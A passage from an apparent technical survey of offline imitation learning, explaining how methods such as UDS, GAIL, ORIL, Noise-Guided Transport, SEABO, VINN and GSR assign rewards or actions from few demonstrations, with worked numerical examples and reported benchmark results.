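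Some of these zeros will be wrong, since the archive contains successes. How much they harm learning depends on which steps they fall on. If a step's true reward is $r$ and a fraction $f$ of its occurrences are labelled, the learner trains on an average reward of $f r$ for that step. If the labels cover a random hundredth of the archive, $f$ is about 0.01 everywhere, so all rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy doesn't change.

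The learner can rank behaviours wrongly when $f$ varies. Suppose a careful placement earns 1 and occurs 10 times with a label and 90 times without, while a sloppy placement earns 0.3 and occurs only in the labelled part. With unlabelled placements counted as 0, the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, so the learner favours the sloppy placement. Good behaviour loses more of its reward when a larger share of it is unlabelled.

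This loss has to be weighed against what else the unlabelled data provide, above all a record of where actions lead. In the analysis by Yu and colleagues, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the horizon, whereas the error from wrong rewards grows only in proportion to it, so adding the data is more likely to help on long tasks. They tested UDS on D4RL's Hopper, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The scores are normalised averages over ten training runs.

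| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Labelled data only | UDS | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the zero rewards clearly caused the harm, because the same steps helped once they had their true rewards. With expert and medium data, the true rewards produced the same drop, so the labels weren't the cause. In the last row, all the expert steps have a reward of 0 and only the random steps have real rewards, yet the policy nearly matches the expert. The likely explanation is that the learner, CQL, is pessimistic, which keeps its policy close to the data. About 99 per cent of that data came from an expert, so such a policy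 will hop well under almost any reward.

A filter repairs much of the damage by admitting an unlabelled step only if the learner's current (pessimistic) estimate of its value is high compared with the labelled steps. This raised the 9.9 to 33.2 and the 64.8 to 78.1.

In the AntMaze tasks, UDS also outperformed methods that learn a reward from the labelled steps. With 10,000 labelled expert steps, UDS scored 82.7 in the medium maze, while training on the labelled data alone scored 17.2. Three methods that trained a reward predictor or a classifier all scored 0. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictors generalised poorly from so few labels. They also note that a trained predictor sometimes overestimates a reward, which the learner then exploits, while UDS never assigns a reward above the true one.

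### GAIL and the classifier as a reward

Trained classifiers nevertheless became the standard approach, largely because of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), which started from a theoretical result about inverse reinforcement learning. Inferring a reward from the expert and then training a policy on it produces a policy whose *occupancy measure*, the distribution of state-action pairs it visits, is close to the expert's. The way the algorithm penalises complicated rewards determines what "close" means. With no penalty, the two distributions must match exactly, which is a serious problem when the recording is small because the policy would have to avoid every state missing from it.

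GAIL therefore uses a softer measure of closeness and estimates it with a classifier $D$, the *discriminator*, which outputs the probability that a step came from the expert. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) writes out the contest between classifier and policy, which with $D$ defined in this way is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

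Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. The classifier learns to separate the expert's steps from the agent's latest ones, and then the policy trains on a reward computed from the classifier's output. Training ends when the two kinds of step are indistinguishable. With the best possible classifier, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the agent's distributions of steps, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

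For any given policy, GAIL's best possible classifier outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_A)$, and SQIL's rewards of 0 and 1 average to the same fraction. The two methods therefore start from the same information but extend it differently to steps that neither dataset contains. GAIL fits a separate network to do this, while SQIL relies on the action values.

A common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which gives 2.3 for a step with $D=0.9$, 0.69 for $D=0.5$ and 0.01 for $D=0.01$. This reward is always positive, which matters when the agent's behaviour can end the episode. A gripper that hovers beside the shelf gets a small reward at every step, while placing the mug ends the episode and the rewards. Reddy and colleagues describe the same bias toward longer episodes in games where the aim is to stay alive, where it helps. On Breakout, GAIL did better than SQIL with the bias but worse without it. Some later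 versions use $\log D-\log(1-D)$ instead, which is negative whenever $D$ is below one half.

### ORIL and the successes hidden in the archive

GAIL needs an agent that acts during training. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, adapted the classifier to a fixed archive and called the result ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning). (When they ran GAIL itself offline, with an off-policy learner, its returns were close to zero.) ORIL has three steps:

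1. Train a network $R(s)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, to separate the expert's states from the archive's. The expert's actions play no part in this.
2. Use $R(s)$ as the reward for every step in both datasets.
3. Train a policy offline with critic-regularised regression, a learner that clones a recorded action only if its estimated value exceeds that of the policy's own choice.

The plain version of the first step minimises

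$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb E_{\text{archive}}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

The second term pushes $R$ towards 0 on every archive state, including those from successful attempts, which become *false negatives*. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, had identified the same problem in GAIL, where an agent that has learned the task still counts as a negative example. They proposed treating the other data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and applied a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, the branch of statistics that deals with such data.

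The correction rests on simple accounting. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the archive. The archive's average loss is then $\eta$ times the loss on its successes plus $(1-\eta)$ times the loss on its failures. Nobody knows which states are the successes, but the demonstrations can stand in for them. Subtracting their part leaves the failures:

$$\eta\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[-\log R]+\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{archive}}[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-R)]\Big).$$

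Suppose that 20 per cent of the steps in an archive are expert-like, and that the network outputs 0.9 on these good steps and 0.1 on the bad ones. When every archive step is treated as a negative, a good step has a loss of $-\log 0.1\approx2.30$ and a bad one $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$. The average loss over the archive is $0.2\times2.30+0.8\times0.105\approx0.545$, most of which comes from the network's correct high outputs on good steps. The correction subtracts this part, $0.2\times2.30\approx0.461$, and leaves 0.084, exactly the contribution of the bad steps.

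If training reaches its optimum in this example, the plain classifier gives good steps $1/(1+0.2)\approx0.83$, the corrected one gives them 1, and both give bad steps 0. In theory, this gain is modest. With unlimited data, the plain output is $p_E/(p_E+p_U)$ and the corrected output is $\eta p_E/p_U$, capped at 1, where $p_U$ is the frequency in the archive. Both rise with the ratio $p_E/p_U$, so the correction changes the spacing between rewards but never reverses their order. Its practical value must come from training on limited data, where a flexible network can learn to single out the hidden successes and push their rewards down to 0.

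The correction can also make the bracket negative, although a real average of these losses can't be. With $\eta=0.5$ in the same example, the bracket comes to $0.545-1.15\approx-0.61$, and the network can lower it without limit by pushing $R$ towards 1 on the expert's states. A flexible network can do the same even when $\eta$ is right, by memorising the demonstrations. Xu and Denil therefore put a floor under the bracket, replacing it with $\max(-\beta,\cdot)$ for some small $\beta\ge0$. The formula in ORIL has no floor. Żołna and colleagues set $\eta=0.5$ for every task, although only about a quarter of their robot-arm episodes succeeded, so $\eta$ serves more as a tuning parameter than as an estimate.

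ORIL still worked in tests on a simulated arm that uses camera images and readings of its own joints. For each task, 161 to 298 successful episodes served as demonstrations, and the rest of 8,000 episodes were left unlabelled. On a sliding task, ORIL's return was 214, compared with 181 for cloning the demonstrations and 312 for the same learner with true rewards. Without the positive-unlabelled correction, ORIL's return was 173. On a stacking task, the returns were 257 with the correction, 232 without it and 300 with true rewards.

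Another of their tasks, in which a simulated fish must swim to a target, is closer to the laboratory's situation. It had one demonstration and 199 unlabelled episodes, about 39 of which belonged to the same top fifth as the demonstration. ORIL scored 518 out of 1,000, and cloning all the data scored 458. The data was fairly good to begin with, which helps explain why cloning all of it worked so well. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the dataset by adding episodes from poor policies, ORIL fell to 448 and cloning to 349.

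### Why one demonstration is hard for a classifier

A demonstration of the mug task has perhaps 200 steps. A neural network can get a perfect training score by memorising them all and outputting 1 for those steps and 0 for everything else. Its reward is then no better than constant labels. Żołna and colleagues measured the effect by training their learner on constant rewards, 1 for expert states and 0 for the archive. The learner's return was 58 instead of 214 on the sliding task, and 208 instead of 257 on the stacking task.

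This is hard to reconcile with the results in AntMaze, where zeros did well and learned rewards failed completely. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. Unlike ORIL, UDS had some genuine rewards. ORIL's classifier had the positive-unlabelled correction. To protect it further against memorising, Żołna and colleagues randomly distorted its input images during training and trained it on only half of the archive before using it to label the whole.

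A classifier can produce a reward with no slope even if it hasn't memorised the expert data. In the simplified case where all expert data for the gripper on a rail lie at $x=1$, agents at $x=0.5$ and $x=0.9$ are both easy to tell apart from the expert. A well-trained classifier outputs almost 0 for both, so moving from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't increase the reward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same defect, since it takes its maximum value, $\log 2$, whenever two distributions don't overlap, however near they are. With one demonstration in a space of many dimensions, the agent's and expert's distributions overlap little for most of training. Users of GAIL-like methods often add a *gradient penalty*, which discourages the classifier from changing steeply between nearby inputs.

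The classifier may also separate the datasets by something irrelevant. If the operator recorded the demonstration in the morning and the archive dates from evenings, the classifier can identify the expert data perfectly from the light on the table. According to Xu and Denil, this problem gets worse as an agent improves, because the real differences in behaviour disappear and leave only accidental ones. One countermeasure, TRAIL, uses the start of each episode, before any meaningful behaviour has occurred. If the classifier can tell expert from non-expert data there, it must be using irrelevant features, and the training procedure penalises it. In ORIL, Żołna and colleagues applied this to the first ten observations of each episode. It did slightly better than the positive-unlabelled correction on the sliding task, with a score of 224, and much worse on stacking, with a score of 178.

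### Noise-Guided Transport

Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, replace the yes-or-no classifier with a different kind of test. They start with a neural network $f^\dagger$ whose weights are random and never change. It turns each input, such as a state-action pair, into a list of 32 meaningless numbers. A second network, $f$, trains to predict these numbers. Its error,

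$$h(x)=\ell\big(f(x),f^\dagger(x)\big),$$

becomes small on inputs like those it has trained on and usually stays large elsewhere, since the only way to predict an arbitrary function is to have seen its values nearby. An earlier method called Random Expert Distillation trained the predictor on the expert's data alone and turned the error into a reward. In the view of Blondé and colleagues, this fails to capture the expert's behaviour well enough in practice.

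Their method adds the agent's data with the opposite sign. The predictor minimises

$$L=\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[h(x)]-\mathbb E_{\text{agent}}[h(x)],$$

so it learns to predict the random numbers on expert steps and to mispredict them on the agent's steps. The reward is $e^{-h(x)}$. An error of 0.1 earns 0.90 and an error of 2 earns 0.14. Predictor and policy train in alternation, as in GAIL, and the policy's learner is soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm.

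As defined so far, $h$ could jump from low to high just beside the expert's data, leaving the reward as flat as a classifier's. To prevent this, the method limits how fast $h$ can change. If $h$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the largest possible gap between its two averages equals the *earth mover's distance*, the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. On the rail, the best $h$ is $h(x)=1-x$ to the left of the expert. An agent at 0.5 then receives a reward of $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ and an agent at 0.9 receives $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$, so the reward rises as the agent approaches the expert, wherever it starts.

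The practical version meets this condition only loosely. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer of the network so that it can't stretch its inputs, and training collapsed without it. But the paper's bound on the slope of $h$ is the sum of the two networks' limits, so $h$ could have a slope of 2 even if each network's slope is at most 1. Blondé and colleagues say that "close enough to 1" suffices. The distance also doesn't fully explain the results, because one of their comparison methods estimates the same distance with an ordinary network and did clearly worse. They suggest that the fixed random targets keep $h$ from growing out of control.

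The main experiments use simulated bodies from the Gymnasium suite, with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Training uses only every twentieth step, so each demonstration provides 50 transitions. The hardest body is Humanoid, which has 376 numbers in its state and 17 in its actions. Across 720 training runs, Noise-Guided Transport reached the expert's level in all the environments and beat the other methods overall. The only other method to make progress on Humanoid with this little data was DiffAIL, which builds its classifier from a diffusion model, but it did poorly in most of the other environments. In a separate set of 72 runs on Humanoid, Noise-Guided Transport learned to walk from as few as 20 expert transitions, and it also worked when given pairs of successive states without the actions.

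Although expert data is scarce, the agent practises for ten million steps in the simulator by default, which takes about five hours on one graphics card for Humanoid. The method processed 712 steps per second on that task, against 741 for the GAIL-style baseline and 659 for DiffAIL. A laboratory with a real arm and a fixed archive can't practise on that scale, and the experiments don't include offline training. The experts were policies trained by soft actor-critic in the same simulator, which makes them easier to imitate than a human operator would be. Blondé and colleagues tuned no method separately for each task, but they did give theirs a special loss $\ell$ for Humanoid. With this *histogram loss*, the method predicts a probability distribution over 21 bins for each random number. The agent learned nothing useful on Humanoid with the simpler loss they compared it to.

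They also reject part of the case for positive-unlabelled learning. They argue that an agent behaves badly for most of its training, so treating its steps as negative examples is reasonable, and they cite earlier results in which the correction did poorly in online imitation. The argument makes sense for an agent that starts from nothing, but not for an archive that contains many successes and whose quality won't change during training. Plain cloning also did very well on Humanoid with 11 full demonstrations (11,000 state-action pairs).

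### Rankings and expert texts

Every method so far aims at the expert's own level, which is a poor target if the expert is clumsy. T-REX and D-REX, two methods from 2019, learn a reward from rankings instead. T-REX takes several trajectories that a person has ranked and trains a network to give better ones higher total rewards. If two trajectories have predicted totals of 2 and 4, the model gives the second a probability of $e^4/(e^2+e^4)\approx0.88$ of being the better one, and training raises this probability if the second is ranked higher. A reward that captures what made some attempts better than others may also apply to behaviour better than any of them, so the learner can aim beyond the best demonstration. D-REX needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. For the laboratory,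 this works only if a clone made from one recording performs well enough for noise to make it worse. Extrapolation is also risky, because the data include nothing better than the best attempt to test the reward on.

Language models raise the same problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers is behaviour cloning. One can instead learn a reward by contrasting the expert's answers with the model's own. Blondé and colleagues see the same logic in direct preference optimisation, a popular training method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and they point to 2024 papers by Wulfmeier and colleagues and by Sun that treat language-model training as inverse reinforcement learning. But preference data include a person's judgement of which of two answers to the same question is better,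 which a handful of expert solutions lacks. A classifier trained on those solutions has the same difficulties as before. Some of the model's answers will be correct and count as false negatives, and if the experts write shorter answers than the model does, the classifier may be able to tell them apart by length alone.

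## Rewards from the nearest expert example

A classifier trained on one demonstration may memorise it, or give almost the same low reward to every step outside it. A reward based on a step's distance from the demonstration avoids both problems, because it needs no trained network and keeps increasing as the step gets closer. *SEABO* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward for offline learning from this distance alone.

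### Labelling a transition

SEABO (search-based offline imitation learning) labels the archive in four steps:

1. Store every transition $(s_e,a_e,s'_e)$ of the demonstration in a search tree.
2. For each archive transition $(s,a,s')$, find the nearest stored transition.
3. Measure the Euclidean (straight-line) distance $d$ between the two.
4. Turn the distance into a reward:

$$r=\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta d}{|\mathcal A|}\right).$$

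The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the rewards and $\beta$ sets how quickly they fall with distance. The number of action dimensions, $|\mathcal A|$, is 3 for Hopper. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a Hopper transition gets a reward of 1 at distance 0, 0.85 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 6, and 0.05 at distance 18.

Dividing by $|\mathcal A|$ lets the same setting work for several bodies. A body with more joints has more numbers in each transition, and distance tends to grow with the number of values compared. At distance 6, a body with six action dimensions gets a reward of 0.61, while Hopper gets 0.37.

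A label depends only on one archive transition and the demonstration. The archive can therefore consist of runs of any length or of unordered fragments, and the same transition always gets the same reward, whatever came before or after it.

Lyu and colleagues discuss a closely related method from online learning, Ciosek's ILR (2022), which sets the reward to 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest expert state-action pair. ILR's theory assumes a deterministic expert whose actions are recorded. SEABO has no comparable theory, only the hypothesis that a transition close to the expert's path is probably good.

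To check this hypothesis, Lyu and colleagues plotted the distribution of SEABO's rewards beside that of the true rewards and found similar shapes. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, which mixes two levels of skill, SEABO's rewards formed two peaks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two sets of rewards can have the same distribution but give high values to different steps.

### How a KD-tree finds the neighbour

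A KD-tree (short for *k*-dimensional tree) stores points so that a search can skip many of them. To build one, the computer picks a coordinate, such as the height of the mug, and a threshold, then divides the expert transitions into those below and those above it. It divides each group again by another coordinate, and continues until only small groups are left. SEABO uses SciPy's *KDTree*, which by default stops dividing a group once it has ten or fewer points.

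To find the nearest neighbour of a new transition, the search follows the thresholds down the tree to the group where the transition would belong and measures the distance to each point in it. The closest point is only a provisional answer, because a closer one may lie across a threshold, so the search then goes back up the tree to check for one.

Suppose the new transition has the mug at a height of 4 cm, the threshold is at 5 cm, and the provisional neighbour is 0.6 away. Every point beyond the threshold differs from the new transition by at least 1 in height alone, so none of them can be closer, and the search skips them. If the provisional neighbour were 1.5 away, the search would have to check beyond the threshold too. Skipping points makes the search faster without changing the answer. With few coordinates, a search among 1,000 points needs roughly ten comparisons instead of 1,000.

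Lyu and colleagues report that SEABO labels a million transitions in about a minute using only CPUs. The tree probably contributes little to that speed. A Hopper transition contains 25 numbers, 11 for each of the two states and 3 for the action. The search can skip the other side of a split only if the split is farther away than the nearest neighbour found so far. This seldom happens, because the distance to that neighbour combines differences in all 25 coordinates, while the distance to the split is measured in only one. According to SciPy's documentation, 20 dimensions is already too many to expect the tree to be much faster than comparing every pair.

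Labelling is fast because the demonstration is small. A locomotion demonstration has at most 1,000 steps, so comparing a million transitions with every step takes about 25 billion subtractions. An ordinary multi-core processor can do this in about a minute. Camera images would take longer, and Lyu and colleagues suggest first reducing each image to a short list of numbers with a pretrained network.

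### Units decide who the neighbour is

Straight-line distance adds differences in centimetres, radians and metres per second as if they had the same unit. Suppose each state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the gripper holds the mug and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the gripper's height above the table in centimetres. The demonstration contains the states $(0,0)$, an empty gripper at table height, and $(1,10)$, a gripper holding the mug at 10 cm. The archive contains $(1,4)$, a gripper holding the mug at 4 cm.

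The distance from $(1,4)$ to the empty gripper is $\sqrt{1^2+4^2}\approx4.1$, and the distance to the full gripper is 6, so the nearest expert state is the one without a mug. Measuring height in decimetres divides the second number by 10. The distances become $\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2}\approx1.08$ and 0.6, and the nearest expert state is now the one holding the mug. The change of units has changed the reward, even though the robot is in the same state.

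A common precaution is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the archive, so that a typical difference is about 1 in every coordinate. This removes the dependence on units but assumes that all coordinates matter equally. If the archive contains a lot of aimless wrist movement and the mug rarely leaves the table, the scaling shrinks differences in wrist angle and magnifies small differences in the mug's height, which may or may not suit the task.

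The same problem arises between states and actions. One could multiply the states by a weight $\xi$ before measuring the distance, but $\xi$ might need tuning for each dataset, which Lyu and colleagues wanted to avoid. They instead included the next state $s'$ in the comparison and found that this gave good results on many tasks. Since $s'$ is usually close to $s$, this counts the state roughly twice in the sum of squares, which is about what $\xi=\sqrt2$ would do. Including $s'$ also adds information about the action's effect.

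### Results with one demonstration

Lyu and colleagues tested SEABO on D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, using the best trajectory in each as the demonstration. They trained IQL on each set of labels with five random seeds. The table gives the total score over the nine datasets.

| Rewards for IQL | Total |
|---|---|
| SEABO | 713.3 |
| True rewards | 692.4 |
| OTR | 675.8 |
| ORIL | 588.5 |
| UDS | 495.1 |

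OTR assigns each step a reward using optimal transport between whole trajectories. Its total comes from new runs in which Lyu and colleagues added actions to the comparison. The original version, which uses only states, scored slightly higher in their tests, at 685.6, and SEABO without actions scored 707.6. Lyu and colleagues took the ORIL and UDS scores from the OTR paper. SQIL, adapted to a fixed dataset with TD3+BC as its learner, scored only 372.2.

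Cloning only the best tenth of the data scored 666.2, compared with 466.7 for cloning all of it. The laboratory couldn't do this, because picking the best tenth requires the true rewards. But the result shows that finding and copying the better runs can close much of the gap between plain cloning and SEABO.

SEABO's lead over the true rewards is 20.9 points, and 14.7 of them come from the medium data for Hopper, where SEABO scored 80.9 and IQL with the true rewards scored 66.2. The choice of demonstration may explain this gap. The demonstration is the best run in that dataset, with a score of 99.5, and someone used the true rewards to pick it out of thousands. Rewarding the learner for staying near that run therefore gives it information about which behavior scores well.

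The medium data for HalfCheetah show the reverse. The best recorded run scored 45.0, SEABO 44.8 and the learner with true rewards 47.4. The learner with true rewards therefore improved on every run in the dataset, whereas the learner with proximity rewards only about matched its demonstration. The pattern is the same on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, where the best run scored 42.4, SEABO 42.3 and the learner with true rewards 44.2. One would expect this from a reward that is highest on the demonstrated path. SEABO can still exceed the best run, as it did slightly on the medium-expert data for Walker2d.

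Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. On the medium-expert data for Hopper, SEABO scored 97.5 with a standard deviation of 5.8, and the true rewards scored 91.5 with a standard deviation of 14.3. With only five seeds, the two reward sources could easily be equally good. With TD3+BC as the learner, SEABO's total was 723.5 against 692.3 for the true rewards, but the medium-replay data for Hopper accounts for a difference as large as the whole lead. SEABO scored 96.3 there, and the true rewards scored 64.8 with a standard deviation of 25.5. Gains and losses on the other eight datasets almost cancel out.

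Tuning also improved SEABO's results somewhat. In the IQL runs, Lyu and colleagues changed $\beta$ for one Hopper dataset and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for another. On the medium-replay data, the default setting gives 87.2 instead of 92.7, which would lower the total to about 708, still a good result. But the laboratory has no rewards with which to measure the final score, so it can't easily use that score to choose $\beta$. It would have to train a policy for each value, run it on the arm, and have someone count the mugs on the shelf.

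In AntMaze, where the demonstration is a run that reaches the goal, SEABO's total score over six datasets was 400.8, compared with 378.0 for the true rewards and 384.0 for OTR. About half of SEABO's lead over the true rewards comes from one large maze, where the scores were 50.8 and 39.6, with standard deviations of 8.7 and 5.8. On a medium maze, the scores were 71.6 and 71.2.

The Adroit totals were 153.6 for SEABO, 116.4 for the true rewards and 122.2 for OTR. Nearly all of SEABO's lead comes from the pen-twirling task. On the human recordings for that task, SEABO scored 94.3 (standard deviation 12.0) and the true rewards scored 70.7 (standard deviation 8.6). Every method scored below 6 on the door, hammer and ball tasks, so the total is almost uninformative about them. The Adroit runs compared only $s$ and $s'$, without the action.

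Lyu and colleagues also tested SEABO in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm with nine degrees of freedom must open a microwave, move a kettle and operate switches and cabinets. SEABO averaged 64.5 over three datasets, compared with 53.3 for the true rewards. They found that it did not perform well on tasks that need high precision, such as assembling IKEA furniture. This may be partly because a reward that falls smoothly with distance is almost the same for a peg in its hole and a peg a few millimetres away, beside the hole.

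### Which settings matter

Lyu and colleagues consider $\beta$ the most important setting. With Hopper's three action dimensions and $\alpha=1$, it changes the rewards as follows.

| $\beta$ | $d=1$ | $d=6$ | $d=18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.00005 | nearly 0 |

If $\beta$ is too small, good and bad steps earn similar rewards. If it is too large, everything except a near-copy of the demonstration earns almost nothing, and the reward is as flat as a memorising classifier's. Values of 0.5 and 1 usually worked well in the experiments. A value of 5 did badly on two of the additional datasets but gave the best result on the medium-replay data for Hopper, so the best value depends on the data.

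Averaging the distance over 5 or 10 neighbours instead of 1 made little difference. This is plausible with a single demonstration, since the steps just before and after the nearest one are usually close to it too. The scale $\alpha$ also made little difference on most datasets, though a smaller value did better on the medium data for Hopper.

The oddest result came from changing the search structure. A Ball-tree, which groups points into nested spheres instead of dividing them by thresholds, scored 712.1, compared with 713.3 for the KD-tree. Both find the exact nearest neighbour, so they should give the same labels, and the difference is presumably training noise. But HNSW, which searches by moving between neighbouring points in a layered graph, scored only 386.4, which is below plain cloning.

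HNSW is approximate and can miss the true nearest neighbour. In their appendix, Lyu and colleagues find that HNSW, unlike the KD-tree, gives high rewards to a small share of the transitions and low rewards to most. They conclude that graph-based search may not suit these datasets, or that HNSW needs different settings for different tasks.

Missed neighbours seem an unlikely cause of so large a drop, because a search among at most 1,000 points should usually find a neighbour that is nearly as close. A simpler explanation may be that the distances were left squared. According to the documentation of nmslib's *HNSW* library, its "l2" option returns the sum of squared differences without taking the square root. According to the documentation of RcppHNSW, an R package for the library, users of the corresponding index had to take the root themselves. If the experiment skipped this step, a distance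 of 6 entered the formula as 36 and gave a reward of 0.002 instead of 0.37. Most transitions would then earn very little, which is what Lyu and colleagues observed.

This is an inference that only the code for that experiment could confirm, and one result fits it less well. On Hopper's medium-replay data, $\beta=5$ worked best, and it also makes rewards fall steeply, yet HNSW scored only 25.8 there. Squaring lowers rewards even more at large distances, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they don't settle the question.

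### Squashing, rescaling and the sign of the reward

Most labelling methods process the raw distance before passing it to the learner. *Squashing*, which SEABO uses, puts the distance through an exponential to keep the reward between 0 and $\alpha$. Without this, one outlier transition at a distance of 1,000 would outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

Squashing the distance with an exponential keeps the order of single steps but can change the order of whole runs. Suppose one run has two steps, each at distance 3, and another has steps at distances 0 and 6. If the reward is minus the distance, both runs total −6. With the exponential and Hopper's default settings, the first earns $0.61+0.61\approx1.21$ and the second earns $1+0.37=1.37$. The exponential thus gives more reward for matching the expert exactly some of the time than for staying moderately close all the time.

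*Rescaling* multiplies all rewards by a constant. This can't change which policy is best, but it can change what a learner does. IQL copies recorded actions with a weight that grows exponentially with their estimated advantage over the usual behaviour in that state. In SEABO's locomotion runs, an advantage of $A$ gives a weight of $e^{3A}$, so an action with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of about 1.35. If all rewards are ten times larger, the advantage is 1 and the weight is about 20, which makes IQL much more selective about which actions it copies. Papers that train IQL on true rewards often rescale them by the range of returns in the dataset. Lyu and colleagues leave this out because $\alpha$ already sets the scale, and they saw only minor differences when they included it.

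Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the agent can end a run early. SEABO's reward is always positive, so it favours long runs, as GAIL's usual reward does. Suppose that placing the mug takes 20 steps at a reward of 0.9 each and ends the run, while hovering near the shelf earns 0.8 per step for 200 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Positive rewards | After subtracting 1 |
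|---|---|---|
| Place the mug (20 steps) | 16.4 | −1.8 |
| Hover near the shelf (200 steps) | 69.3 | −17.3 |

With positive rewards, the robot earns a higher total by hovering than by placing the mug, even though placing it is closer to the demonstration at every step. If every reward is between −1 and 0, each extra step lowers the total, so finishing quickly is better. Lyu and colleagues subtracted 1 from the rewards in AntMaze, as is usual for IQL there, and found that this improved the results.

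In Hopper and Walker2d, a run ends when the body falls over, so negative rewards would favor policies that fall early. At −0.2 per step, the discounted return is about −2 for falling after ten steps and about −17 for running for 200 steps. SEABO therefore keeps its rewards positive in locomotion. The right sign depends on whether ending early means success or failure, which the designer has to know because it can't be inferred from the distances.

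### Simpler rules and a network in place of the search

Later work has changed the recipe in two ways. The simplest rule that Dong and colleagues tested sets the reward to minus the distance to the closest expert state and ignores actions. They use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their magnitudes, so $(1,4)$ and $(2,8)$ count as identical. For the squashing, they use one default setting that they did not tune.

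*From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) replaces the search for the nearest expert example with a network's prediction error. Like Noise-Guided Transport, it trains one network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network, here on pairs $(s,s')$ from one demonstration. Noise-Guided Transport also trains the predictor on the other data with the sign of the loss reversed, but this method does not. After training, the predictor is frozen, and its error on each archive transition is squashed in place of the distance.

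Training is very short, with 100 updates on 32 transitions each in locomotion and AntMaze, and 10 updates on 16 transitions each in Adroit. The computation needed to label a transition no longer depends on the number of demonstrations, which would help with a large expert collection but matters little with a single recording. However, the method replaces a distance that can be computed by hand with an error that depends on how the network generalises. The choice of units matters too, since coordinates with large values have more influence on a network's output.

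### Copying the neighbour's action

If the demonstrations include actions, a robot can use the search directly as a policy. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, call this VINN (visual imitation through nearest neighbours). A neural network first learns, without any labels, to turn camera images into short lists of numbers. At each step, the robot finds the $k$ demonstration images whose numbers are closest to those of its current view, and takes a weighted average of the actions recorded with them:

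$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-d_i}a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-d_i}}.$$

With three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the weights are about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. SEABO's reward is also based on the exponential of a distance, but here the exponential weights the expert actions, and the method uses no reward or reinforcement learning.

Pari and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors with a hand-held gripper and a camera, and worked out the actions from the camera's movement. In 30 trials on the same three cabinets, VINN opened the door 80 per cent of the time. Behaviour cloning with the same image features succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and cloning that trained the whole network on the demonstrations never succeeded. When they covered the signs and the handle of one cabinet, VINN still opened it in 7 trials out of 10, and cloning in 1. When they also covered both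 storage bins, both methods failed.

The image features were essential. When the search used features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, the robot never opened a door, although the errors in predicting the recorded actions were only slightly larger than VINN's. A small prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee success at the task. The question of which differences should count, raised earlier by the choice between centimetres and decimetres, also applies to images.

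Averaging also works only if a mixture of good actions is itself a good action. If one recording passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the averaged action steers the robot into it. VINN needs expert actions to copy. If the laboratory added its archive of old attempts to the search, the robot would copy the failures along with the successes.

### Searching for a route to the goal

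Yin and Abbeel (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval*, use the search to tell mistakes from good moves. Their method, GSR, is for recordings of human demonstrations that all end in success but contain mistakes, such as dropping an object and having to try again. GSR first builds a graph in which every few frames of a recording become a node. Each node has an edge to the next node in its recording, and the last node of each recording has an edge to a shared goal. GSR then connects nodes from different recordings if their images look alike, so a path can switch between recordings.

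The value of a move is minus the number of steps on the shortest path to the goal that starts with that move. Suppose two recordings contain nearly the same view of the gripper above a mug. In one, the next move leads to a firm grasp and the goal is 4 steps away, so the move's value is −4. In the other, the mug slips and the goal is 10 steps away, so the value is −10. For each node, GSR retrieves similar nodes and divides a training weight among them in proportion to the exponential of a weighted sum of similarity and value. If the two views are equally similar and value is multiplied by 0.5 in that sum, the firm grasp gets $e^{3}\approx20$ times the weight of the slip. GSR then trains a policy on the reweighted data by behavior cloning.

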